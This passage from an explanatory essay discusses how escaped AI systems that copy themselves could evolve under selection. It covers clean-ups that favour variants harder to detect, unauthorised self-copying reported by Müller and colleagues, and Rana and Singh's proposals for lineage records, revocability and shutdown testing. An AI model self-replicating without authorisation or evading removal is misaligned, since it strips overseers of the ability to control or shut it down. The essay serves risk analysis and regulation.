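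The harm doesn't depend on evolving intelligence from scratch either. Self-replicating programs that began with a few dozen bytes reached plateaus, but an escaped AI would begin with whatever abilities its developers had given it. Selection would only have to preserve or redirect them, as it did when *E. coli* evolved to feed on citrate by using a gene it already had. An escaped AI's inherited traits could also make it less dangerous. A reader of Boudry's essay on the brooms pointed out that feral dogs are still much friendlier than wolves, and suggested that a feral AI would keep many of the traits that people had selected.

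This danger arises only if an AI can get itself copied, its copies inherit differences that affect their success, and people have lost control over which copies survive. Without copying, there is no growing population for selection to act on. If all the copies stay identical, they may spread like an ordinary computer worm, but they won't adapt. If people can find and delete any version they don't want, they still control selection, as breeders do. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already shown they can copy themselves without authorisation, but say this is not yet a result of evolution.

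Once all three conditions hold, an incomplete clean-up can make the problem worse. Suppose each clean-up removes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only half of those with a rare variant that is harder to detect, and the survivors then multiply again. If one copy in a million has the variant at the start, the variant's share of the population rises to about 0.05% after one clean-up, 20% after two and 99% after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

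Boudry accepts this and thinks feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but he doesn't expect it to destroy humanity. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been adapting to each other for decades without a global catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral AI. The history of computer viruses is some reassurance, though most of them can't adapt without a programmer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes Müller and colleagues' suggestion that an AI might find and add the code it needs, as bacteria pick up genes from one another. Defenders used to viruses written by people may have less time to respond to one that changes itself.

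Whether a clean-up would succeed depends on the average number of surviving copies that each copy produces, a measure epidemiologists also use. If each copy makes two more before it stops running and defenders remove 60% of the new copies, the average is 0.8 and the population shrinks to about a tenth in ten generations. If defenders remove only 40%, the average is 1.2 and the population grows about sixfold in the same time. A shrinking population could therefore start growing if a variant arose that was better at avoiding removal.

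Regulators would need to act before anyone had to measure that number in the wild. Rana and Singh propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can start new copies or instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting or retraining;
- whether rewards, popularity or the ability to avoid removal affect which versions persist;
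- whether it has access to outside resources such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

A system can have these properties even if its underlying model never changes, because its prompts and memories may be inherited instead. Testing the model alone could therefore miss them. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to record which versions descended from which, and to release a system only if it can't acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. They would also require developers to be able to revoke every variant, and to test in advance that shutdown still works in unfamiliar conditions.

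Most of these rules are yes-or-no, so a regulator could check them more easily than a vague warning about evolution. They don't yet specify how much variation, or how long-lasting a memory, should count as dangerous. But a regulator could apply the ban on unsupervised copying before those thresholds are set, because the other properties can't produce an evolving population without copying.
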